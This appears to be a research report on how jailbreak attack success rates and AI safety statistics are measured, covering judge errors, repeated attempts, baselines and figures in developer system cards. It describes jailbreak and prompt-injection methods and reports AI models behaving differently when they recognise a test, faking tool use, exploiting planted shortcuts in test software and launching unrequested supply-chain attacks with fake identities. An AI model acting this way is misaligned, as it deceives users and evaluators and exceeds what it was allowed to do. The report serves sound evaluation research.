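Robustness curves and forecasts both start from measured success rates, so any fault in those rates affects both. Several groups have recently re-examined published rates or repeated the experiments behind them. They found that some comparisons were between rates that measured different things, and that some rates were due in good part to the judge's mistakes.

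Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The estimands must match (conceptual coherence), and each rate must be a sound estimate of its estimand (measurement validity). To define an estimand, a researcher has to state which responses count as harmful, which requests the attacker might make, what access and resources the attacker has, and how the results of several attempts at a request combine.

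### One response against 392

Huang and colleagues reported that varying the decoding settings succeeded on 89% of requests to Llama 2 13B, compared with 31% for an attack called GCG, which uses the model's parameters to search for a string of characters to add to the request. They ran the GCG search for 500 steps and then generated one response with the final string, whereas with their own method they had 392 responses to choose from.

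When Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the decoding experiment, the one-shot success rate for this model stayed near 20% at most settings. GCG's rate was 31%, so it might well have been the more successful method if the comparison had used single responses. They suggest a fairer test, which is to take 392 of the 500 strings from GCG's search and count a request as successful if any of them works, though GCG would still use far more computation.

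The same kind of mismatch can occur between metrics that share a name. In a large 2024 comparison of attacks, Chu and colleagues use "Top-1" for the share of requests that succeed under at least one variant of an attack. The paper that introduced the GPTFuzzer attack uses the same term for the success rate of the single best variant. The first figure can be much higher.

### Asking again as a baseline

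Chu and colleagues tested 17 attacks on eight models, with about 50 attempts per request, and compared them with a baseline of sending each unaltered request once. The best attack on Llama 2 7B succeeded on 88% of requests, plus or minus four points. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 requests without any attack, 50 times each at a temperature of 2.0, and 83% of them received at least one response that the judge counted as harmful. Most of the other attacks in the original comparison scored below 60% on this model.

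The 83% figure is too uncertain to rank against 88%. The two studies used different judges, and incoherent text at such a high temperature probably caused some false successes. The paper also lists the model as Llama 2 7B in the main text but as Llama 2 13B in the appendix. The objection to the original comparison holds whatever the exact figure, because comparing a 50-attempt rate with a one-attempt baseline doesn't separate the effect of the attack from the effect of 49 extra attempts. A paper that reports an any-of-50 rate for an attack should also report the any-of-50 rate for plain requests.

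### Requests that no policy forbids

Even that fairer baseline is misleading if some of the requests are harmless. Chu and colleagues intended their 160 requests to violate the usage policies of large AI companies. Models answered between 31% and 52% of them on the first plain attempt, and between 80% and 94% in some categories. Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found that many did not violate any reasonable version of those policies. These included requests for tips on using adult dating apps and for an explanation of how paid subscriptions to adult websites work.

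They then checked the ten requests about political activities against the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. One request clearly could not be answered without violating the policy, two clearly could, and the other seven were borderline. Several asked only whether the model could do something, such as write campaign material. Chu and colleagues had reported success rates above 80% in this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as a striking failure of OpenAI's safeguards.

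Requests that a model has no reason to refuse raise both the plain baseline and the attack's score. They also undermine comparisons between kinds of harm. If the requests about adult content are mild and those about hate speech are extreme, a model will seem weaker on adult content, whatever its real weaknesses are.

### How judge errors enter a rate

Measurement validity also depends on the judge. Suppose a share $\alpha$ of a model's responses is truly harmful. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful responses that it flags, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless responses that it flags. Flagged responses come from both groups, so the expected one-shot rate is

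$$\text{measured rate} = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha).$$

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how two equally safe systems can get different scores from a judge that is equally accurate on both. The table adds the error rates that their figures imply.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True harmful-response rate | 50% | 50% |
| Judge's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
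| True positive rate | 76% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 16% | 30% |
| Measured rate | 46% | 60% |

The judge makes the same number of mistakes on each system. On system A it mostly misses harmful responses, and on system B it mostly flags harmless ones. A tester who knows both error rates can reverse the formula:

$$\alpha = \frac{\text{measured rate}-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}.$$

This gives 50% for both systems. It works only if the tester has measured the judge's errors separately for each system, which Chouldechova and colleagues say researchers rarely do.

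False positives matter most for safe models. If a judge flags 90% of harmful responses and 5% of harmless ones, the measured rate is 47.5% for a model with a true rate of 50%, but 6.7% for a model with a true rate of 2%. Almost three quarters of the second model's apparent failures are mistakes by the judge.

Judge errors have affected published comparisons between models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Andriushchenko and colleagues, who found that two judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviors for a harmful one but seldom made this mistake with other models. In the same paper, the attack's success rate was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% with a judge built on ChatGPT, which reverses the order of the two models.

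Beyer and colleagues found a further case in a study by Guan and colleagues, who compared OpenAI's o1 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 313 harmful requests. With an automated judge, o1 responded safely to 87.5% of requests and Claude to 78.9%, a significant difference (p = 0.004). With human labels, the figures were 92% and 90%, and the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.38). Compared with the human labels, the automated judge overcounted unsafe responses from both models, but much more for Claude.

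The p-values are approximate, because Beyer and colleagues estimated the automated scores by counting pixels on a chart. Their test also treats the two sets of responses as independent, although both models answered the same requests. A paired test could detect a smaller difference, but it would need the result for each request. Beyer and colleagues don't dispute the original study's overall conclusion, which also rests on larger internal datasets.

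### How errors grow with the number of attempts

False positives add up over repeated attempts just as real successes do. For a model that never responds harmfully, the expected any-of-K rate is

$$1-(1-\text{FPR})^K$$

if the judge's errors are independent.

| False positive rate | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 39.5% | 63.4% |
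| 5% | 5% | 40.1% | 92.3% | 99.4% |

A judge that correctly classifies 99% of harmless responses would therefore produce an any-of-100 rate of 63% for a perfectly safe model if its errors were independent. The rate is lower if errors repeat. When a model repeats the same refusal to a request, a consistent judge gives the same verdict each time, so extra attempts add no new errors. Errors are closer to independent when responses are long and varied.

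A judge needs a false positive rate of about one in 2,000 to keep the false any-of-100 rate below 5%. A tester would have to see no errors on about 6,000 harmless responses to be confident of that, by the rule of three. Checking the flagged responses by hand is usually less work. In a test of 100 requests with 100 responses each, a 1% false positive rate would produce about 100 false alarms, which one person could read in a day. Beyer and colleagues recommend such screening, particularly for attacks that make many attempts.

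Existing judges make far more than one error in 2,000. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six judges on sets of 400 and 330 human-labeled responses. The best was JADES, which splits a harmful request into smaller questions and scores how well the response answers each one. It agreed with the human labels on 92.3% of the first set and 95.2% of the second, with false positive rates of 5.8% and 3.9%. The JailbreakBench judge agreed on 85.5% of the second set, but only 64.7% of the responses it flagged were harmful.

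These false positive rates don't belong directly in the table, because most responses in a repeated-sampling test are plain refusals, which are easy to judge. The second set contained no refusals. If 10% of a safe model's responses are harmless but not refusals, and the judge wrongly flags 3.9% of those and nothing else, its overall false positive rate is 0.39%, and the false any-of-100 rate is still 32%.

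Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, found judges to be much less reliable. They collected human labels for 6,642 responses from four open-weight models under several attacks. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, four widely used judges did only slightly better on average than a coin flip. One of them, the HarmBench classifier, agreed with human labels on 88.3% of the first set in Mu's test.

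The choice of responses probably explains much of the gap. Schwinn and colleagues labeled only responses that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out the ordinary refusals that judges get right. Their result therefore doesn't mean that judges are no better than chance on a typical test, and it is more relevant to any-of-K rates, where the score depends entirely on flagged responses. Schwinn and colleagues also found that Best-of-N, the attack from Hughes and colleagues, benefited disproportionately from false positives, although Hughes and colleagues avoided this problem in their original results through manual review.

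The paper is unclear about how many of the flagged responses were false alarms. It reports 1,437 harmful responses and 5,205 harmless ones, but gives the percentages as 78% harmful and 22% harmless, the reverse of what the counts imply. The counts are more plausible, because the paper also reports fewer responses at higher human harm ratings.

Schwinn and colleagues correct an attack's score by multiplying it by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that are truly harmful. This can overcorrect an any-of-K rate. If a request has five flagged responses and each independently has a 22% chance of being truly harmful, the chance that at least one is harmful is 71%, not 22%. Schwinn and colleagues do recommend collecting several flagged responses per request, and checking all of them would avoid the problem.

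### A hundred samples of fifty plain requests

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of judge affects the results when a model answers the same request many times. They sent 50 unaltered harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, 100 times each. They used a temperature of 0.8, the default in Ollama, a popular program for running open-weight models. The table gives the share of requests with at least one success.

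| Judge | Any-of-100 rate |
|---|---|
| Keyword matching (no listed refusal phrase in the response) | 100% |
| Fine-tuned classifier from Huang and colleagues | 80% |
| Qwen3 30B, scoring how specific and convincing the response is | 50% |
| Informal reading by one of the authors | about 42% |

With one response per request, all three automated judges had scored this model zero. The 100% figure means only that every request got at least one response without a stock refusal phrase. Some of those responses were incoherent text containing words from the request.

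It is harder to say whether the 50% figure reflects real harm. Nobody has measured the error rate of this Qwen3 judge, and a false positive rate of 0.7% would produce 50% over 100 attempts for a perfectly safe model. The person who informally read the responses largely agreed with the judge about which requests had succeeded, which counts against that explanation. But that person applied a personal standard, and Nguyen and colleagues ask for the result to be treated as an informal observation. Most likely, a model that refused all 50 requests when each was tried once would answer a substantial minority of them within 100 attempts, without any attack and at an ordinary temperature.

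The choice of judge also changed which attack appeared most successful. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on three open-weight models. Translating requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, ranked first under keyword matching, with an average success rate of 96.0%, and last under the Qwen3 judge, with 2.7%. They read Vicuna's 50 responses to this attack and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Keyword matching counts such a response as a success because it contains no refusal.

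No judge was consistently the strictest. DeepInception, an attack that wraps the request in a science-fiction story, scored zero with the fine-tuned classifier on all three models and averaged 37.3% with the Qwen3 judge. Some of these gaps may come from differences in which responses each judge scored. When an attack produced several responses, keyword matching counted the attack as successful if any of them succeeded, while the classifier scored only the one that a separate model had picked.

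A further test on Vicuna changed the number of attempts. Originally, the request-rewriting method was given up to 25 responses in five separate searches, while DeepInception was given one.

| Attack on Vicuna | Original limits | At most five responses each |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting | 64% | 16% |
| DeepInception | 32% | 66% |

The ranking reversed, and chance is unlikely to explain changes this large, although Nguyen and colleagues ran each version only once and don't claim statistical significance. The test can't separate the effects of fewer responses and fewer searches, because rewriting lost 20 of its responses and four of its five starting points. DeepInception's improvement came only from repetition. If every request had been equally likely to succeed, five attempts would have raised its rate from 32% to about 85%, so the successes were concentrated in some requests.

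### Ten verdicts on one response

Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), of Qualcomm, propose an all-of-K rule, under which an attack prompt succeeds only if the judge labels the result harmful in all K evaluations. They tested four attacks on five open-weight models, with two versions of Meta's Llama Guard as judges. Requiring ten harmful verdicts instead of one lowered success rates by 12 to 24 percentage points. For the PAIR attack, the rate fell from 96% to 80%.

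The results of Monteuuis and colleagues show that their ten-verdict rule tests whether the judge is consistent, although their example of an attack prompt that works in only five of ten attempts suggests that it tests whether the model complies reliably. When they set the judge's temperature to zero, the success rates for one verdict and ten verdicts were identical in every case. The ten verdicts must therefore have concerned the same response, since new responses from the model would have varied. A lower success rate with ten verdicts therefore doesn't show whether an attacker's prompt will work again.

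Monteuuis and colleagues also describe the lower figure as a correction of an upward bias. Requiring ten harmful verdicts removes many false positives, but it also removes true successes. If the judge recognizes a harmful response 90% of the time, that response has only a 35% chance of being judged harmful ten times in a row. A majority vote or a judge at temperature zero would remove the noise without this loss, although a deterministic judge can still be wrong every time.

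The paper contradicts itself about the effect of the judge's temperature. The introduction says that raising it from 0 to 1 inflates single-verdict success rates by up to 54 points. The results section says that raising it lowers success rates by 15 to 54 points, with the largest drop, from 86% to 32%, for the Crescendo attack with ten verdicts. The results section is more believable, because a more random judge is less likely to give the same verdict ten times.

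The number of requests is also uncertain. The main text attributes some large swings to a set of ten prompts, where a single changed verdict moves the rate by ten points. The appendix gives confidence intervals for 1,000 prompts with five random seeds each. At a success rate of 50%, those 5,000 results would have a margin of error of about 1.4 points. With ten prompts and five seeds, the margin would be about 13 points, and larger if results for the same prompt tend to agree across seeds. If the study used only ten prompts, many of the differences it reports could be noise.

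Monteuuis and colleagues surprisingly advise that researchers need not report the temperature of the model under attack. Changing that temperature from 0 to 1 moved success rates by up to 18 points, with no consistent direction, and never changed how the attacks ranked. But they insist on reporting the number of verdicts, which moved rates by 12 to 24 points, so 18 points is not negligible. The sample was also small, and may have been too small to measure a real effect of temperature. Elsewhere in the paper, they write that success rates are sensitive to the model's temperature and call reporting it good practice.

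Their experiment also doesn't cover the case where temperature has mattered most. It started from attack prompts that a search had already found to work, whereas Chouldechova and colleagues measured the rise in any-of-K rates on well-guarded requests. Omitting the temperature may be acceptable in a ranking of four attacks, but a report on an open-weight model should include it because users set it themselves.

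They also report a more convincing result from applying the same strict rule during the search for an attack prompt. Keeping only prompts that passed ten times raised the final ten-verdict success rate by 12 to 30 points compared with keeping any prompt that passed once. Two papers could therefore report rates 30 points apart for the same named attack because of a search setting that neither mentions.

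### Small faults in the attack software

Some differences between published rates come from code that most readers never see. Llama 2 7B, for example, begins every reply with a whitespace token, and the attack software has to include that token in the text it tries to make the model produce. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG against the model with and without the token. After 250 steps, the attack succeeded on 91% of requests with it and 63% without it, so omitting the token made the model look considerably safer.

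An attack's target text can also bias its measured success rate. Most automated attacks search for a prompt that makes the model start its answer with a phrase like "Sure, here". A model that usually agrees in different words is harder to push toward that phrase, so it looks more robust than it is. One defense, R2D2, trained a model against GCG. The model was fairly robust to other attacks that aimed for the same phrases, but remained vulnerable to PAIR, which relies on them much less.

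Beyer and colleagues also found that popular attack software often fails to exclude control tokens and other sequences that a user could never produce by typing. They recommend filtering these out so that every attack counted would work in a real chat window. Filtering is right when the rate describes attacks on a hosted model, but it would understate what the user of an open-weight model can do, because that user can feed the model any sequence of tokens.

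Judges can distort the comparison further. Beyer and colleagues ran ten attacks on 25 models and scored about 5.3 million responses with two common judges, the HarmBench classifier and one from StrongREJECT. The gap between the attack success rates under the two judges varied widely, even among four models derived from the same Mistral 7B, and reached 25% for some attacks and 24% for some models. Without human labels, they can't tell which judge was more accurate, but at least one must have been wrong or used a different definition of harm. They ask anyone who proposes a new attack or defense to check about 100 judgments by hand.

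Readers can seldom correct such problems after publication. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define success ambiguously and omit the calculation from the code they release. They had to run new experiments because the stored data from earlier experiments wasn't detailed enough. If a tester saves every response, others can at least score the same text with a different judge.

### The case for current practice

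Beyer and colleagues give the best arguments against their own position. Small request lists let university researchers try ideas that they couldn't afford to test on thousands of requests, and a large enough effect is detectable even with a small list. The second argument holds for extreme results. If an attack succeeds on all 50 requests in a list, the true rate is above 94% with 95% confidence. But if it succeeds on 25 of them, the true rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 64%, too wide a range to compare two similar attacks.

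A second argument is that language is ambiguous and no judge will ever be perfect, so researchers should keep improving automated judges, the only practical way to score millions of responses. This is a good reason to use automated judges, but papers should still report their error rates. Reading 100 responses by hand takes very little work compared with running the attacks.

The broadest argument is that machine learning has advanced quickly with flawed measurements before. Image generators, for example, improved greatly while researchers criticized the standard metrics for disagreeing with human perception. Some of the re-analyses support this view for rankings. Monteuuis and colleagues found the same order of attacks with one verdict or ten, and Nguyen and colleagues found that Vicuna had the highest average attack success under all three of their judges. Other rankings changed under re-analysis,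 including those of the translation attack and the two Claude models.

A stable ranking may be enough for a researcher choosing between two defenses, and later papers can correct a mistake. But a developer deciding whether to release an open-weight model needs to know how often it fails and after how many attempts, and can't recall the model if the judge turns out to have been wrong.

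## Evidence about real use and the figures developers report

Testers can measure the harmful-response rates that go into a use-weighted rate, but the weights depend on how people use a model after its release. A company that hosts its model can see far more of that use than a developer who publishes the parameters for download.

### What a hosted provider can measure

OpenAI has used its own traffic to predict how often a new model will misbehave. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) picked user messages at random from conversations with an earlier ChatGPT model, kept each conversation up to that point, and had the new model write the next reply. Another model checked these replies for 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as producing sexual content or deceiving the user about tools. The researchers used the share of flagged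 replies as their forecast, then ran the same checks on real replies after the release and compared the rates.

The study covers about 1.3 million conversations with four GPT-5 models between August 2025 and March 2026. Across 60 forecasts, predicted and actual rates correlated strongly (r = 0.91 on a log scale), and the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rates. The correlation overstates the simulation's accuracy because some kinds of misbehavior are thousands of times more common than others, so even a crude forecast would rank them roughly correctly. For GPT-5.4, assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model worked about as well overall as the simulation. But the simulation beat that assumption on 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehavior whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

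The simulation's worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. To find out why, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer messages from its own real traffic and compared the results with its real replies. Because the model and the conversations were the same, any remaining gap had to come from how the simulation ran the model. This source of error accounted for most of the largest errors and affected the worst forecasts more than the use of old conversations did. Without it, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect that the main cause was a difference between their sampling software and the software that serves users.

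The rates also changed while a model was deployed. For a typical kind of misbehavior, the rate varied more during one model's deployment than from one model to the next. Some of this variation may come from OpenAI's updates to the system prompt. A use-weighted rate therefore needs a date, and data from a trial before release can't fully replace later measurements. Jones and colleagues similarly note that trials with early users narrow the gap between test queries and real ones but don't capture later changes in use.

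Even OpenAI's sample covers only part of how people use its models. Williams and colleagues left out business accounts, the coding product Codex, conversations with file attachments, and the API that other developers use to build on the models. Those developers can write their own system prompts, so the sample probably misses much of the variety in configurations. It also leaves out temporary chats and users who opt out of having their data used to improve models, and someone planning a fraud might well prefer both of those options.

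These production rates are calculated over all replies, not just replies to harmful requests, so they can't stand in for attack success rates. If one message in 1,000 asks for something harmful and the model complies with 10% of those, the production rate is 10 per 100,000. A model that receives a harmful request once in 10,000 messages and always complies has the same rate. The production rate measures how often harm occurs, and a reader who wants to know how well the model refuses has to divide it by the share of messages that are harmful requests.

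Production data does have one advantage over any list of test requests, which is that a model is less likely to think it is being tested. When Williams and colleagues asked a model to tell tests from real use, it labeled at least 98.9% of the conversations from each type of traditional test as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones. The rate for the simulated conversations was much closer to the rate for real ones. If a model behaves more carefully when it recognizes a test, its measured rates of unsafe behavior will be too low in every configuration, and accurate weights can't correct that.

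### What an open-weight developer has to infer

The developer of an open-weight model can count downloads, but the count doesn't show how much each copy is used. One copy might never be run, while another serves a company's million customers. The count also doesn't show whether the person who downloaded the model kept the recommended template or wrote a system prompt.

Software defaults are slightly more informative. Nguyen and colleagues used Ollama's default temperature of 0.8 for two of their models, but 0.6 and different top-k and top-p values for the third, Qwen3 8B. A default shows which settings people get if they change nothing, but not how many people do that. It can also conflict with the developer's advice. Llama 3.1's recommended temperature is 0.6, so a user might run it at 0.6 or 0.8, depending on whether the model's own settings or the software's take effect. Testing at both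 takes little extra work and covers many users who never change the setting.

Public conversations can partly replace private records as a source of requests. WildChat contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, whose participants got free access to ChatGPT models in return for letting researchers publish their chats. Sheahan and Carroll, two OpenAI researchers, had five of the company's models write new final replies to about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the rates of misbehavior with those in real traffic (*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, 2026). About 95% of the predictions were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. In related tests by Williams and colleagues, the average error was a factor of 2.4 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent OpenAI traffic.

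A factor of 2.4 is good for public data, but it applies to ordinary chat. For the six kinds of misbehavior most closely tied to agents, such as misreporting finished work, Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times as large as for the rest. About two thirds of the conversations in their sample have no more than two user messages, so they contain little that resembles a long task with tools. Few of the people who agree to publish their chats are likely to want help with a crime, either.

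An open-weight developer should expect larger errors than OpenAI's because it doesn't know how people configure its model. Sheahan and Carroll ran both sets of conversations through the same software with the same safeguards, so they knew the configuration and had to approximate only the requests. WildChat's conversations came from a hosted service, so they don't show which templates, temperatures or filters people choose when they run a model themselves. A developer could use WildChat to estimate a harmful-response rate in each of several configurations, but to combine those rates it would still have to guess how often people use each configuration.

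### How much the weights matter

In the four-configuration example, the use-weighted rate was 1.79% when the stripped configuration had 1% of use. If its share grows to 5% and the company's own app loses the same amount, the rate becomes

$$0.76 \times 1\% + 0.12 \times 2\% + 0.07 \times 5\% + 0.05 \times 40\% = 3.35\%.$$

The change equals the share that moved multiplied by the difference between the two configurations' rates. Here that is 4% × 39 points, or 1.56 points. Weights therefore matter most when the configurations' rates differ greatly. The table adds a second invented model, with rates of 3%, 3%, 5% and 10% in the same four configurations.

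| Stripped configuration's share of use | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.40% | 3.14% |
| 1% | 1.79% | 3.21% |
| 5% | 3.35% | 3.49% |
| 10% | 5.30% | 3.84% |
| 20% | 9.20% | 4.54% |

Once the stripped configuration makes up more than about 5.4% of use, the second model has a lower rate than the first. A hosted provider can look up that share for its own service, but an open-weight developer probably can't, so a claim that one of these models is safer "on average" would depend on a guess about that share.

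The developer can report a range instead. If the stripped configuration plausibly accounts for 1% to 10% of use, the first model's rate lies between 1.8% and 5.3%, and the second's between 3.2% and 3.8%. Each rate changes linearly as use shifts from the app to the stripped configuration, so calculating it at 1% and 10% gives its lowest and highest values. When several shares are uncertain, the highest rate comes from giving the most dangerous configurations as much use as the assumptions allow.

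Unlike a confidence interval, such a range doesn't shrink when the tester collects more responses, and it has no probability attached. It depends on which weightings someone judges plausible, so a developer who wants a low figure can choose a narrow set. Publishing the rate in each configuration guards against this by letting readers apply their own weights. It also helps to publish the share at which the conclusion changes, here 5.4%, because readers may have a view on whether the share in real use is above or below that without knowing the exact figure.

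The weights given to different settings sometimes hardly affect the summary. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the company's September model, reports how often agents caused unintended outcomes, such as unauthorized purchases, in simulated workplaces. OpenAI ran each model with and without the default instructions about when to ask the user for approval. The older GPT-5.6 Sol caused such outcomes in 8.0% of cases with the instructions and 18.8% without them. Astra's rates were 3.0% and 3.4%. If 10% of use lacked the instructions, the weighted rate would be 9.1% for Sol and 3.04% for Astra. OpenAI designed these tasks to be difficult, so neither figure predicts the rate in ordinary work, but a reader needs much less information about how often the instructions are present to summarize Astra's results than Sol's.

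### A few determined users in a large average

An average over requests does not show how many people receive harmful responses. In the original example, 10,000 of a million harmful requests use the stripped configuration, and 4,000 of those succeed. If 10,000 people each made one of these requests, about 4,000 people would get a harmful response. If ten people each made 1,000 of them, and every attempt had a 40% chance of success, all ten would almost certainly get at least one. The use-weighted rate is 1.79% in both cases.

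Adding determined users also barely raises the average rate of harmful responses. Suppose another 100 people each make 50 attempts in the stripped configuration. Their 5,000 requests produce about 2,000 harmful responses, which raises the overall rate from 1.79% to 1.98%. Practically all 100 people get what they want, but a company watching the average might attribute the small rise to ordinary variation.

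The company could report the share of users who ever receive a harmful response, instead of the share of requests that produce one. This would help somewhat, but 100 successful attackers among a million users are still only 0.01%, and one person can open several accounts. A separate any-of-K rate for attackers, measured in the configuration they would choose, is more informative.

A weighted average treats each configuration's share of use as fixed, but people looking for harmful responses move to whichever configuration gives the most. Once someone posts on a forum that a model complies more often without its system prompt, more of these people use it that way, and last month's weights give too low a rate of harmful responses. Adding ordinary users to the sample doesn't correct this, because their behavior hasn't changed.

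### The statistics in 2026 system cards

OpenAI builds its "Production Benchmarks" from real conversations that its existing models handled badly. It runs them in one configuration, without the filters and other safeguards that surround the model in ChatGPT. The score is the share of safe responses to these deliberately hard conversations, so it does not estimate how often the model responds safely in production. OpenAI warns in its cards for both Astra and GPT-5.4 that the error rates do not represent average traffic.

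Williams and colleagues tested on earlier models whether benchmarks of hard conversations can still show if a failure is becoming more or less common. When the rate of a misbehavior in real use had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the benchmarks predicted the direction correctly 54% of the time, which is close to chance. Simulated deployment was right in 92% of the same cases. The comparison covers at most a few dozen cases, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Such benchmarks remain useful for checking whether a new model has fixed known failures, but a better score is weak evidence that users will see fewer of them.

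Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, also publishes single-response rates. According to *Section 8*, a third-party summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, the model responded harmlessly to 97.84% of single-message requests that broke the rules, about 1.4 percentage points less often than Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview therefore responded harmfully to 2.2% of these requests, almost three times the rate of about 0.8% for Opus 4.6. The any-of-50 rate, the share of requests that would draw at least one harmful response in 50 tries, can't be determined from the published score and could be anywhere from 2.2% to 66%.

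Other figures account for repeated attempts. The Astra card plots what OpenAI calls the "worst-case defender success rate" against the number of attempts an attacker is allowed. With n attempts, the model succeeds only if it avoids unsafe help in every one, so the statistic is one minus the any-of-n rate. "Worst case" means the worst of several attempts by the attackers OpenAI chose, not the worst configuration, because all attempts target the same model without production safeguards.

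Two of OpenAI's results for Astra give the same number, 8.5%, for very different quantities. In a September article about the model's release, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, so it did not refuse 8.5%. The system card reports an attack success rate of 8.5% in a prompt injection test by Gray Swan, a company that builds tools for attacking AI systems. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as a web page. The attack success rate is the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds, averaged over the harmful behaviors tested.

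Astra's 8.5% after 15 attempts is compatible with a single-attempt rate anywhere from about 0.6% to 8.5%, depending on how the successes were spread over the behaviors. For GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 27.0%, the range is 2.1% to 27.0%. Astra did better than Sol after 15 attempts, but these ranges overlap, so the 15-attempt figures alone can't establish which model did better on a single attempt.

In OpenAI's own prompt-injection test, Astra resisted hidden instructions in 99.79% of queries, up from 96.23%, so the failure rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%. Gray Swan's 8.5% is higher than extra attempts alone can explain, because an average failure rate of 0.21% per attempt can produce at most 3.1% after 15 independent attempts, however the failures are spread. Gray Swan's attacks must therefore have been more effective against Astra than OpenAI's, even though Gray Swan tested a version with safeguards.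 One likely reason is that OpenAI generates its test attacks with an automated attacker called GPT-Red and uses the same approach to train the model. Gray Swan's 1,810 attacks came from its own public contests, so Astra had probably been trained less on attacks like them.

A similar selection effect favors newer models in OpenAI's jailbreak results. According to the system card, attacker models wrote the prompts in its fixed jailbreak test to defeat earlier GPT models. Sol therefore faced attacks aimed at models like itself, and some of Astra's advantage may come from being unlike those models. OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker it had not used in training, but that addresses a separate problem. If OpenAI built its cyber test in the same way, the rise from Sol's 59% to Astra's 91.5% overstates how much harder Astra would be to jailbreak with new attacks designed against it.

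Rates at several budgets are easier to interpret when they come with the configuration. Superalign, a website that summarizes Anthropic's prompt-injection tests of Claude Opus 4.6, gives these results:

| What the agent was using | Safeguards | Attempts | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphical interface | Off | 1 | 17.8% |
| Graphical interface | Off | 200 | 78.6% |
| Graphical interface | On | 200 | 57.1% |
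| Coding tools in a terminal | Off | 200 | 0% |
| Coding tools in a terminal | On | 200 | 0% |

These figures are secondhand, though VentureBeat also reports from an Anthropic card that persistent attackers succeed more than half the time. Going from one attempt to 200 more than quadrupled the success rate, and safeguards reduced it by about a quarter. The largest difference was between the graphical interface and the coding tools, which an average over the two would hide. The 78.6% success rate within 200 attempts also shows that some scenarios were harder to attack than others, since attacks would have succeeded in practically all of them if they had been equally vulnerable.

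### Astra with its cyber classifiers switched off

Some companies now release one model in several configurations, which makes it harder to give a single harmful-response rate for the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as two configurations of a single model. Fable, the version for general use, has extra safeguards that stop it from doing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, so a harmful-response rate for one version can't describe the other.

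The UK AI Security Institute's September 2026 result for Astra comes from a pre-release version tested with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). In 29.2% of the simulated runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack that nobody had asked for, on targets outside its assignment. Such attacks compromise software that other people's systems depend on. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3%. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* adds that Astra created fake identities in independent tests described in OpenAI's system card.

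The 29.2% figure is an estimate of how often one version of the model takes a particular unrequested action in a particular simulated task, without the classifiers that provide one layer of protection. It isn't an attack success rate, because no attacker requested the action. It also isn't a rate for the public service, which would depend on the rate with the classifiers on, the share of use without them, and how often real tasks resemble the simulated one. If 1% of comparable tasks ran without classifiers, the weighted rate across all comparable tasks could range from 0.29%, if the classifiers stopped every such action, to 29.2%, if they stopped none.

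OpenAI's tests produced the opposite ranking of the two models. In one of them, the company gave each model extremely difficult hacking exercises and planted a shortcut in the surrounding test software. In these runs, also without production safeguards, Sol attacked the shortcut 55.4% of the time and Astra never did. Both results can be correct, since a model that leaves planted shortcuts alone may still attack outside targets in a different task. OpenAI says Astra's zero doesn't establish that it would respect every limit in real settings. A card that reported only one of these tests would mislead readers about which model stays within its assignment.

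For a hosted model, the 29.2% result with classifiers off mainly applies to the company's own staff, selected testers and anyone who gets around the classifiers. If a developer released the parameters of a comparable model, any user could run it without classifiers, so the result would no longer describe an unusual setup.
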